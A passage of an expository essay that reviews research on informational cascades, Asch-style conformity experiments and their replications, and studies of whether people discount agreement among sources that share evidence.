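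A cascade in the model lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. Each doctor chooses what is best for her own patients and has no reason to consider what others will learn from her choice. Nobody publishes results or sees how earlier doctors' patients fared.

The agreement is fragile only if people also realise how little evidence it contains. Someone who mistook ten prescriptions for ten independent good results would put the odds at 1,024 to 1, and the public trial would reduce them only to about 114 to 1. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people make this mistake. Each participant saw a private number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers so far. The right method was to add their own number to the previous person's estimate, which already included the earlier ones. About 75% did this, but the other 25% counted some of the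 earlier numbers more than once. When four people answered at a time, the right method was harder and required subtracting some earlier estimates. Participants rarely did so, and on average they would have done better to ignore their predecessors.

Cascades also depend on each choice revealing little about the evidence behind it. If every doctor announced a precise probability that the drug works, others could work out her result from it, and no cascade would form. The same would be true if doctors finely adjusted the drug's dose to match their beliefs. But adding a single compromise option can stop people learning from each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which people choose 0, ½ or 1, the truth is 0 or 1, and the penalty is the square of the error. A person whose evidence is right 70% of the time can expect a penalty of 0.30 if she follows it and 0.25 if she chooses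 ½. She therefore chooses ½ whatever her evidence, as does everyone after her, so their choices reveal nothing about what evidence they have.

Even with only two choices, people eventually reach the truth if there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be. Someone will have evidence strong enough to justify disagreeing with the majority, but this can take a very long time because such strong evidence is rare.

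### Do real people follow the queue?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first laboratory test, published in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each participant privately drew a ball from it, then guessed in turn which urn it was, having heard all the earlier guesses. A draw indicated the right urn two times in three, the same accuracy as the doctors' results. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

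This doesn't prove that the participants reasoned as the model assumes. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found in their own experiment that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than ideal reasoning did. The two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same choice whenever a person's own draw agrees with the earlier guesses.

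Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and reached a similar conclusion. When following others was the better choice but meant going against their own draw, most participants stuck with their draw. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, though anything above even odds would have justified switching. In these situations they earned 53% of what they could have, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random.

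The bias is real but smaller than Weizsäcker estimated. He had estimated how good each choice was partly from how often each urn and colour happened to come up, although the participants knew the true odds. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used the true odds instead and analysed 30,683 decisions. The two analyses had about 95% of their data in common. When people should have gone against their own draw, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. When they should have followed it, they did so 92% of the time. Their mistakes tended to cost them little, as they earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid in the first situation and 93% in the second. The average participant went against her own draw once the odds against it reached about 1.6 to 1.

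In the coin-toss model, the odds that Carol's bad result is misleading are only 1.25 to 1, so a typical participant in her place would have followed her own result. That would have been a small mistake for Carol, but it would have let Dan learn what she found. Real cascades should therefore start later than the model predicts and be right more often. They can still be wrong, because enough agreement eventually persuades most people to follow the others.

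In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying always makes a group worse, using 606 participants. Each urn held ten balls, six of one colour and four of the other. Participants guessed the majority colour 20 times, seeing a new draw after each guess. In some groups of eight, they saw every member's draws. In others, they also saw every member's guesses, which added no evidence about the urn.

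Participants who also saw other people's guesses were right about 5% more often. Most of the benefit came when the numbers of red and green draws were close. In those cases, 79% of their guesses matched the colour drawn more often, compared with 73% among people who saw only the draws. People misjudge even simple evidence, and seeing others' guesses helped correct their mistakes. When one colour was well ahead, participants largely ignored others' guesses. This fits Kelly's view that other people's beliefs remain a useful check on how we interpret evidence we have already seen.

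Agranov and colleagues also ran groups whose members saw each other's guesses but only their own draws. These groups did better than people working alone but worse than groups that saw all the draws. With only the guesses public, groups of eight were no more accurate than groups of four, but they were right about 10% more often when the draws were public too. Extra people evidently help much less when they share only their conclusions. However, groups in this experiment were less likely to get stuck on a wrong answer than the doctors in the queue, because everyone kept receiving new evidence and could change their mind.

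### Songs and comments

Outside the laboratory, we see events unfold only once, so it is hard to tell whether a popular choice became popular by accident. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this by running eight copies of the same music market. On its website, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

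In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less so than among people who chose independently. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Measured by the independent group's downloads, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and both the inequality in popularity and the disagreement between worlds increased.

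In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts then falsified the counts by reversing the true ranking, so that 12,207 new participants saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs people listened to but did not change their taste. Once someone was listening, the counts made no difference to whether they downloaded the song. A good song could therefore fail because few people ever played it. This differs from a cascade, in which people have private evidence and set it aside, but it may still matter for beliefs, since people can't be persuaded by evidence they never look at. However, the experiment cannot show a crowd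 settling on a falsehood, because there is no correct answer to which song is best.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor on the effect of a single vote. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments on a website similar to Reddit to receive a fake positive vote, a fake negative vote or no fake vote. The first person to see a comment with a fake positive vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with ratings about 25% higher on average.

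The fake negative votes attracted more negative votes but even more positive ones, so the comments ended up with about the same ratings as those the researchers had left alone. Muchnik and colleagues suggest that any early vote encouraged more people to vote, and that people generally prefer to vote things up. Readers therefore corrected for the fake negative votes but added to the advantage that fake positive votes created. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, the difference can't be due to quality. It is unclear how long such an advantage would last on a question of fact, where someone could post a decisive correction underneath.

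### When scientists share their data

The doctors would have avoided their mistake by publishing their results. Scientists do publish, yet a community that shares all its evidence can still settle on the wrong answer if it stops collecting evidence too soon.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is slightly better. They start with different opinions of the new treatment. In each round, every scientist uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, shares her results with her neighbours in a network, and uses theirs to update her opinion. If everyone comes to think that the new treatment is worse, nobody tries it again, so the mistake becomes permanent.

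Zollman compared networks in which everyone sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each scientist hears from only two neighbours. The fully connected communities reached agreement faster, but they agreed on the worse treatment more often. When everyone is connected, an unlucky run of results with the new treatment reaches all the scientists at once and can lead them all to abandon it. In a ring, those results spread slowly, and scientists who haven't heard about them keep testing the new treatment.

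Less communication between scientists isn't always better. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model under a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that sparse networks did noticeably better only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small studies and a new treatment that was barely better than the old one. On easier problems, nearly all communities found the better treatment, and the well-connected ones found it sooner. Zollman later found that scientists with strong initial opinions can also keep a community testing an unpopular option for long enough to judge it properly. But when those scientists were also poorly connected, their disagreement lasted too long.

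The scientists in Zollman's model care only about which treatment is better. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, James Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor added a preference for doing what one's neighbours do. A scientist may then use the old treatment while believing that the new one is better, which deprives her community of both her honest opinion and the data she would have produced on the new treatment. Conformity generally made communities less likely to reach an accurate consensus, and some split permanently into groups with different beliefs and practices. The outcome depended on the shape of the network and on how much the scientists valued conformity compared with success. If one treatment is much better than the other, a scientist loses more by copying her neighbours. Fear of dissenting in public can affect beliefs outside science in a similar way.

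Both models leave out much of what scientists do, such as arguing, proposing a third treatment or paying someone to test an idea that most people have given up on. They also assume that everyone updates correctly on the evidence they receive. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) found that people in laboratory networks reacted too little to new information and copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Some of the networks could not have pooled their members' information even if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

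## Do people give way to a majority they can see is wrong?

People in a cascade follow others because they can't see the answer for themselves. The psychologist Solomon Asch tested what happens when they can. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes an experiment in which 123 male students each joined a group of about eight others for what looked like an eyesight test. The experimenter put up one card with a single line and another with three lines, and everyone said aloud in turn which of the three matched the single line. The others were confederates, whom Asch had told what to say. The real participant sat second from last, so he heard nearly all their answers before he gave his own.

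In six of the 18 rounds the confederates answered correctly, which helped make them credible. In the other 12 they all chose the same wrong line, which was too long or too short by ¾ inch to 1¾ inches. They had instructions not to argue with the participant or act surprised when he disagreed.

### A third of the answers

Students who judged the same lines alone got 0.7% of their answers wrong, compared with 36.8% for participants facing a wrong majority. Those participants differed widely. Of the 123, 29 never gave a wrong answer and six always did, while the median participant gave three wrong answers in 12 rounds. The 35 participants (28%) who gave at least eight wrong answers made 62% of the errors.

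About 76% of participants gave way at least once, and about 95% defied the group at least once. According to the British Psychological Society, Griggs surveyed 20 textbooks and found that 16 gave the 76% figure and none gave the 95% figure.

More than half of the people who gave way had done so by the second rigged round, and only 7% held out for the first half of the session and then yielded. Asch also ran a version with 36 rigged rounds to see whether people would give way more often as the session went on, but the error rate stayed almost level throughout.

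| Condition | Participants | Errors in rigged rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone, in writing | 37 | 0.7% |
| Facing the majority, answering aloud | 123 | 36.8% |
| The same, with 36 rigged rounds | 19 | 37.6% |
| The same, after a warning that the experimenter would measure the lines at the end | 11 | 36.7% |
| Facing the majority, answering in writing | 14 | 12.5% |

People gave way more often when the majority's mistake was smaller. In a version where participants compared two lines at a time, they erred 57% of the time when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch and 26% when they differed by three-quarters. People could easily see even the smaller difference when nobody contradicted them. Asch concluded that even when people judging alone are certain of what they see, a challenge can shake their certainty more for some differences than for others.

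### What the participants said

Asch interviewed each participant straight afterwards. Most had felt some doubt, including many who never gave way. They wondered whether they had misunderstood the instructions, whether the lines created an optical illusion or whether something was wrong with their eyes.

Those who gave way did so for different reasons. Some decided that so many people couldn't be wrong, which is informational influence, and a few of them said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experiment. Others still saw the lines correctly and knew their answers were false, but couldn't bear to look peculiar, which is normative influence. A very few insisted that every answer they gave had looked right to them. Asch thought it more likely that their judgement had become confused than that the lines had looked different to them.

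Several participants suspected that the rest of the group was copying the first speaker. That suspicion should have made the agreement nearly worthless as evidence, as it is in a cascade. Participants who kept to their own answers took the suspicion as a reason to trust themselves, but some others who shared it still went along with the group.

The error rate also leaves out people who began to believe the majority but still reported what they saw. One 18-year-old who gave way only once said he thought the others were probably right, "but I answered as I saw". He felt the experiment required an honest report. If Asch had asked him to bet on the length of the lines, he might have bet with the majority.

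These interviews are weak evidence about how common each motive was. Asch did not report how many participants showed each kind of yielding, and participants were often guarded, especially before they learned about the trick. When he asked 58 of them how often they had answered against their own first choice, nearly everyone who had given way understated the number. The average understatement across the whole group was four rounds. Experiments that vary the social pressure but keep the lines the same provide better evidence.

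### An ally, or a piece of paper

In one variation, a confederate gave the correct answers while the others gave wrong ones. *Conformity*, a textbook chapter on Asch and his successors by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that this reduced conformity to 5%. The participant was still heavily outnumbered, so if he had been counting votes, one more on his side should have changed little. The drop suggests that much of the original effect was normative, since it is easier to disagree when someone else does too. But the ally also provided information. If somebody else saw the lines as the participant did, bad eyesight was no longer a good explanation for his disagreement with the majority.

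Asch's version with written answers isolates the pressure better, because the participant still heard the same wrong answers. The experimenter told him he had arrived too late to join the public part and should write his answers down. Errors fell to about a third of their usual level. The comparison is rough because there were only 14 participants. The answers weren't fully private either, since all but one participant assumed the experimenter would compare them with the group's. Deutsch and Gerard also found fewer errors when they hid participants from one another with partitions and had them answer by pressing buttons.

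The psychologist Richard Crutchfield developed a method that uses no confederates. Participants see answers that the experimenter has invented but presents as other people's, then give their own privately. Mercier and Morin cite Rod Bond's 2005 meta-analysis, which statistically combines many such experiments. They report that people almost entirely ignore the group when the task is as easy as Asch's and answers are private. On harder perceptual tasks, the group strongly influences even private answers, and its influence grows with the number of people who agree.

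So most of the conformity on a question as clear as Asch's seems to be normative, with people giving answers they don't believe. Informational influence matters more when people are unsure of the answer, as they are about most disputed questions of fact.

### Seventy years of repetition

The best-known summary of this research, a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, covered 133 studies using Asch's line task. They found more conformity in collectivist cultures, where people put more weight on their group, than in individualist ones. Conformity in the United States had also declined since the 1950s. Adetula and colleagues point out that 116 of the 133 studies took place in the United States or Europe.

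Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that the 44 closest repetitions of Asch's experiment in Bond and Smith's analysis had an average error rate of 25%, well below Asch's figure. But recent experiments outside the United States have come closer to his result. One with 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina found an error rate of 35%. Franzen and Mader ran the largest recent one in 2021 at the University of Bern in Switzerland.

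Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people, each of whom sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, six of them rigged. Without payment for correct answers, participants made errors in 33% of the rigged rounds. Only three of the 210 recognised Asch's experiment or suspected the confederates, so the experiment's fame doesn't seem to have affected the results. Of the personality traits measured, only openness was clearly linked to conformity, and more open people gave way less often. Intelligence and self-esteem made no clear difference.

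Franzen and Mader call their 33% error rate a perfect replication. It is close, but they deliberately made six of the ten comparisons difficult, and the error rate in individual rigged rounds ranged from 10% to 47%. They also had no control group judging alone, so some of the errors on the difficult lines may have had nothing to do with the majority.

### Paying people to be right

Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so Franzen and Mader offered about half of theirs one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. The error rate was 33% without this reward and 25% with it. Some people evidently went along with the majority because they lost no money by doing so, and a reward larger than one franc might have reduced the errors further.

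Earlier studies they cite reached different conclusions about how money affects conformity. Baron and colleagues had 90 people identify figures they had seen, after hearing two confederates give wrong answers. A chance to win $20 cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and people chose that answer more often when they could earn money for being right. Fujita and Mori found that individual rewards eliminated conformity, but only ten people received them, and some participants may have noticed the trick.

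Most of these results make sense if money makes people try harder to be correct. Someone who can see the right line should then ignore the group, while someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question should follow it. But Andersson and colleagues found that individual rewards made people conform less when predicting stock prices, which fits this explanation less well because stock prices are hard to predict.

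### From lines to politics

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates all answered yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. When the confederates said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, but only 29% did when the confederates said no. For whether citizens should have more liberties, the figures were 81% and 33%. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and describe it as astonishingly close to the result for lines.

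The 38 points can't be compared directly with Asch's similar figure, because Asch compared people facing a majority with people judging alone, while the 38 points are the gap between people under pressure to say yes and people under pressure to say no. If one group raised agreement and the other lowered it, the gap is the sum of the two effects, which average about 19 points each. That is still a large effect, but only about half the size of the one Asch found. The questions were also mild ones that the students may never have thought about much.

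Participants gave these answers aloud, so they may not have meant them. Crutchfield had found a similar gap in the 1950s with anonymous answers. He asked people whether free speech is a privilege that society may suspend when it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who answered without hearing from a group, 19% agreed. Of the 50 who believed that others had agreed, 58% did. The samples were small, but anonymity makes fear of the group a less likely explanation.

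### Trusting oneself too much

Research on advice suggests that people trust majorities too little, contrary to the impression that experiments like Asch's can give. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, such as the number of calories in an apple, then see other people's estimates and may revise their own. Mercier and Morin report that participants sensibly revise their estimates more when the advisers agree closely. But egocentric discounting still leads them to give their own estimate too much weight, as it does in cascade experiments. In some experiments simulating a search for food, participants ignored other people's choices altogether.

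Researchers also disagree about how people respond as a majority grows. One theory holds that people follow majorities more than in proportion to their size, so if 70% of others choose an option, a newcomer will choose it more than 70% of the time. A rival theory holds that the newcomer will choose it less than 70% of the time. Mercier and Morin find no decisive evidence for either. If the others judge independently and are right more often than not, someone with no evidence of her own should choose the majority's option every time, so even the newcomer in the first theory might be too cautious.

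These findings are compatible with Asch's because the two kinds of research use different standards. Asch counted every wrong answer as a failure of independence, whereas researchers who study advice ask how much weight other people's opinions deserve. By the second standard, a participant in Asch's experiment had good reason to doubt himself. People judging these lines alone were right more than 99% of the time. If seven such people independently agreed and an equally accurate eighth disagreed, the odds in favour of the seven would be trillions to one.

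The seven were not independent. A shared misunderstanding or a trick was far more likely than a series of separate mistakes, and there was in fact a trick. But the participant couldn't rule out that the problem lay with him. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the answers in the rigged rounds were correct. Asch's design can't settle whether people in general can tell independent agreement from mere numbers.

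### Twenty minutes later

Most of these experiments record what people say within moments of hearing the group, so they can't show how long a false belief would last or whether it would survive better evidence. After revealing the trick, Asch showed some of the same lines again to the participants who had given way at least six times. They judged all of these lines correctly, and some were astonished at the answers they had given 15 or 20 minutes earlier. But by then they knew that the majority had been acting. People outside the laboratory are rarely told that, and they often have nothing as easy to recheck as the length of a line.

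A few researchers have looked for changes of opinion that outlast the group's presence. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied 58 students at Pennsylvania State University, which had fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, during a child abuse scandal. They asked students privately whether the university should have fired him, then put some of them in a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes with people who all took the opposite view. When they asked again in private, a third of those students had changed their minds because of information the group gave them, and another tenth, at most five people, had responded to social pressure alone.

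Mallinson and Hatemi also mention an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst in which people faced a unanimous group, without any discussion, and their political attitudes stayed changed afterwards. So conformity can be more than temporary, outward agreement. But both experiments concerned opinions, which have no correct answer to return to. Someone who gives way on a question of fact may go back to the truth as soon as she is alone, but anyone who heard her has already counted her as part of the majority.

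## Can people tell informed, independent agreement from mere numbers?

Some of Asch's participants suspected that the group was copying its first speaker but went along with it anyway. They answered in front of the group, so their answers don't show whether they could tell how strong the agreement was as evidence. Psychologists have since tested this more directly by showing people others' opinions in private and varying how many opinions there are, where they come from and who holds them.

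### Fifteen votes to five

The simplest case is a bare vote count. Oktar, Lombrozo and Thomas Griffiths (2024) ran three online experiments with 886 people in the United States. They asked participants to imagine a game show in which audience members vote on whether a statement is true. In the first two experiments, participants saw only the result, such as 12 votes for "true" and 17 for "false", and judged how likely the unseen statement was to be true.

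The researchers compared the answers with three rules. The first uses the share of votes, after adding an imaginary vote to each side so that small juries count for less. The second uses the margin between the two sides. The third estimates how reliable the jurors are from how much they agree. The table applies each rule to two juries that each favor "true" by ten votes.

| Rule | 15 votes to 5 | 110 votes to 100 |
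|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 73% | 52% |
| Margin, if each juror is right 51% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated reliability, if anything from 50% to 100% is equally likely beforehand | 99% | 75% |

The share rule, which the researchers call Bayesian, matched people's answers best. In the first two experiments, it described about three-quarters of participants better than the other rules. In the third, where people saw real trivia statements and had to combine the votes with what they already believed, it was the best match for fewer than half.

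*A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* reproduced these results almost perfectly. But in the third experiment, the share rule was most accurate on measures that penalise large misses heavily, while the margin rule was most accurate when every percentage point of error counted the same.

The share rule is Bayesian only under the odd assumption that a statement has about a 75% chance of being true if 75% of jurors call it true. If jurors vote independently and do clearly better than chance, a vote of 15 to 5 is much stronger evidence than that. So people who roughly report the share of votes give a clear majority too little weight, unless they suspect the jurors of guessing. Mercier and Morin reached a similar conclusion from earlier experiments.

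### Four articles and one economist

A vote count leaves out where the voters got their opinions. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked 240 people to read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. For a second group, the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

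The second and third groups both had one expert on each side. But compared with the third group, ratings were 15 points higher when four experts were optimistic and 13 points higher when four articles cited one optimistic expert. Yousif and colleagues call this the illusion of consensus. It resembles what economists call correlation neglect, treating related pieces of evidence as if they were separate. The result was the same among participants who correctly picked out every expert's name from a list, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

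Four more experiments varied the design. The table shows how many points each kind of agreement added to the ratings, compared with reading one report on each side.

| What participants read | Four sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
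| News articles, counting only people who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

The student essays were meant to rule out the explanation that readers expect journalists to check their experts. Students lacked the expertise to do so, yet the result hardly changed. In the fourth experiment, the researchers first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited separate sources or shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose a shared source. Even those who chose separate sources were then swayed by the repeated expert.

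Yousif and colleagues' conclusion that people were equally confident in both kinds of agreement is a little too strong. The six-point gap in the fourth experiment wasn't statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. In the third experiment, a clear gap appeared once the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and again when they repeated the experiment. People probably discounted the repeated expert slightly, but far less than they should have.

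Participants were much better at discounting repetition when the claim was about a bear sighting. When several articles relied on one student who claimed to have seen the bear, participants gave them little more weight than a single report. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion of independent agreement is strongest for claims that are hard to know, such as economic forecasts, and weaker for events that anyone present could have seen.

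### Hearsay, television and coloured balls

Mercier and Miton (2019) reached a more favorable conclusion about people's ability to recognize when agreement isn't independent. Their participants learned what three friends thought of a restaurant, and gave the friends' agreement less weight if all three said they had heard about it from the same person. Participants also discounted majorities whose members had all witnessed the same event or shared a motive. However, they didn't discount majorities whose members had similar cognitive traits, even though people who think alike can make the same mistakes.

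In *Social influence and informational independence*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020) argued that neither study had isolated the effect of a shared source. A friend who mentions Peter may never have eaten at the restaurant, so participants may have been discounting hearsay instead. The newspapers in the other study may have chosen experts who agreed with them. Sulik and colleagues therefore showed 200 people five cartoon townspeople who watched the news and then predicted a mayoral election. In one version, four of the five watched the same channel, and in another only two did. Participants moved their estimates towards the townspeople's by almost exactly the same amount in both versions.

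Adults can take shared evidence into account when they see it for themselves. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Amy Whalen and colleagues with two jars of balls. One jar holds five red balls for every yellow one, and the other holds five yellow for every red. An experimenter secretly picks a jar. If three people each draw a red ball from it and a participant draws a yellow one, the odds are 25 to 1 that the jar is the mostly red one. If all three looked at the same red ball, the odds are even. Adults favoured the majority when its members had drawn separate balls, but showed no preference when its members had all seen the same ball.

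Readers of the news have a harder task, because they must work out for themselves what each expert's opinion is based on. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) proposed that this uncertainty causes the illusion of consensus. Four economists may all rely on the same official figures, and a reader who suspects this has little reason to give four economists more weight than one. When the researchers emphasised that the original sources had used separate data, participants gave more weight to separate sources. Connor Desai told Open Forum, in *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, that explaining how the sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions helped.

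People vary widely around these averages. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 75 people, who each rated 60 claims before and after reading four social media posts about each one. When the four posts agreed and cited different sources, people typically changed their beliefs by 23 points more than when the posts split two against two. Citing different sources rather than the same one made a difference of only two points on average.

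Most participants ignored whether sources were separate or shared. But 22% found separate sources more persuasive and 8% found a shared source more persuasive, typically by about nine points in both groups. The difference between separate and shared sources was no larger for events that someone could have witnessed than for forecasts, which counts against Yousif and colleagues' explanation of the bear. *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), a study of 78 people and 60 claims, also found that most people ignored whether the sources were separate, and that only 23% consistently preferred separate sources.

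Most of these experiments used no more than five reports. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. After four favourable posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. From then on, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, produced the same pattern. However, both experiments used a single topic, and the researchers excluded people who badly misremembered the experts' names, so the results probably overstate how alert people usually are to repetition.

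### Carelessness or a fair inference?

In these participants' defence, an often-cited source may be a good one. Connor Desai and colleagues report that people who repeatedly saw the same expert often considered him especially credible for that reason. Coady made the same point about followers. If several writers looked for an economist and all chose the same one, he is probably better than average. In Alister and colleagues' experiment, each social media user explained how the source had persuaded them, so participants could reasonably have concluded that four people had each assessed it and found it convincing.

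This defence can justify giving an expert whom several articles cite more weight than an expert whom only one article cites, but it can't easily justify giving him as much weight as four experts. Suppose ordinary economists are right 70% of the time. If four of them agree after studying separate data, the odds are about 30 to 1 that they are right. The economist whom every article cites would have to be right about 97% of the time to deserve the same weight, and it is hard to believe that anyone forecasts the Japanese economy that well.

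The results with the cartoon townspeople also count against the defence. Sulik and colleagues told some participants that the townspeople had chosen the channel they trusted most, and others that the channels were random. If people were crediting sources that others had chosen for their quality, participants who were told the channels were random should have given the townspeople less weight. Both groups of participants gave them about the same weight.

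But people aren't simply counting reports either. If they were, their confidence would have grown with each new post about the crops, whoever it cited. The levelling off fits Coady's argument, because after a few citations there is little left to learn about an expert's reliability. It's also possible that people needed several posts to notice the repetition, or got tired of it.

Alister and colleagues' results suggest that people differ in how they interpret frequent citation of a source. A few may treat it as a recommendation, more discount it, and most don't seem to consider the question. Treating it as a recommendation is risky when writers choose sources whose conclusions they like. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study of 45 blogs that deny climate science, 80% of which relied on a single website called Polar Bear Science. If the bloggers cited it for that reason, the number who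 did so is no evidence of its quality.

### One expert against many

Even young children don't always follow the larger group. According to Gelpí and colleagues, Shiri Einav found in 2014 that children were less likely to endorse a majority's view when the majority had no privileged knowledge. Emily Burdett and colleagues found that at least some children preferred to learn from one expert over a non-expert majority.

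Children take longer to learn that agreement is worth less when people have copied each other. In a later experiment by Einav, 8- and 9-year-olds preferred the answer of a group whose members had worked separately, but 5-year-olds preferred that of a group whose members had looked at each other's answers. The younger children may have thought that anyone worth copying must be good. In another experiment, children heard groups report which way a hamster had run. Six-year-olds, but not 5-year-olds, trusted a group more if its reports came from three original informants rather than one.

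Gelpí and colleagues gave 4- and 5-year-olds the task with the jars. In their first experiment, with 108 children, whether the adults in the majority had seen separate balls or the same one made no difference to the children's choices. When the only dissenter was another adult, the children's choices were close to chance. When the children had drawn the contrary ball themselves, they sided with the three adults only about a quarter of the time. That was a serious mistake if the adults had drawn separate balls, since the odds were then 25 to 1 in the adults' favour.

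In a version where the children saw the evidence without hearing anyone's opinion, they chose sensibly. So they could weigh evidence, but had trouble working out what other people had seen. Adults who did the task with the jars showed no egocentric discounting, meaning they gave their own ball no more weight than another person's.

Research on adults has mostly varied expertise or numbers without testing how people weigh one against the other. Alister and colleagues cite studies in which a source's expertise affected how persuasive people found it. Keith Ransom, Andrew Perfors and Rachel Stephens (2021) found that the number of posts for and against a claim influenced beliefs more than the variety of people posting or of arguments they offered. People's confidence in their own knowledge also matters. They often mistake a superficial grasp of a subject for a detailed one, and making them feel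 ignorant makes them more receptive to economists, according to *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*.

These findings don't show how many lay people it takes to outweigh an expert in most adults' minds. An experiment could tell participants that the expert is right 90% of the time and each lay person 55%, then add independent lay people who disagree with the expert until participants switch sides. The right number is about eleven, so participants who switched after three would be giving numbers too much weight, and those who still sided with the expert against fifty would be giving them too little.

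### Does agreement make people look competent?

Outside the laboratory, people often don't know who the experts are, and they may use agreement to find out. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue that this can be reasonable. People who know a subject guess close to the truth, and therefore close to each other, while the guesses of people who know little are scattered. In simulations of people who were independent and had no shared bias, those who agreed tended to be more competent. But their agreement was always much stronger evidence that their answer was right than that they were competent.

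In the first of six experiments, 200 British participants saw numbers that strangers had guessed in a game. The participants knew nothing about the game or how good the players were. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the players' ability at 4.75 on average when the guesses were close together and 3.52 when they were far apart.

People didn't always adjust for how the agreement had come about. In the second experiment, they were slightly more confident when players with similar guesses had discussed the game at length than when those players had guessed separately. That may be sensible, because discussion often improves estimates.

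Participants' mistake in the third experiment is harder to excuse. Three experts predicted the value of a stock, and in one version all three had invested in it and would profit if others believed their predictions. Agreement among these experts was almost worthless as evidence, since all three had the same reason to give similar numbers. It still raised their perceived accuracy by 0.9 points, about half of the 1.9 points it added for experts with nothing to gain. Participants noticed the conflict of interest but didn't discount the agreement enough.

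Pfänder and colleagues suggest that people may trust scientists whose work they don't understand partly because they infer competence from agreement. The same inference can hurt an expert minority. If two engineers who tested a bridge's bolts are outnumbered, someone who can't assess the evidence herself may infer that they are bad engineers and give less weight to their findings. If the engineers in the majority all relied on one faulty inspection report, their agreement has misled her about both the bridge and which engineers to trust.

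## Why does a false majority belief outlast the evidence against it?

People also cling to unpopular beliefs, so blaming the majority for a false belief's survival requires evidence that majority support has an effect beyond ordinary stubbornness. It could, because people hear a popular belief more often, and doubters may keep quiet or misjudge how many others share their doubts. Some doubters even criticise those who speak up.

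### Keeping a belief that most people reject

*How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2025) presents the paths to persistence model, which describes four ways in which people keep a belief despite knowing that millions disagree. Suppose a woman believes that the Moon landings were faked and learns that most people disagree. She may decide that those people are ignorant, biased or less intelligent than she is (the informational path). She may think the question is a matter of opinion, or that nobody can know the answer (the ontological path). She may expect to lose friends or her sense of who she is if she changes her mind (the functional path). Or she may never give the disagreement enough thought to revise her belief (the computational path).

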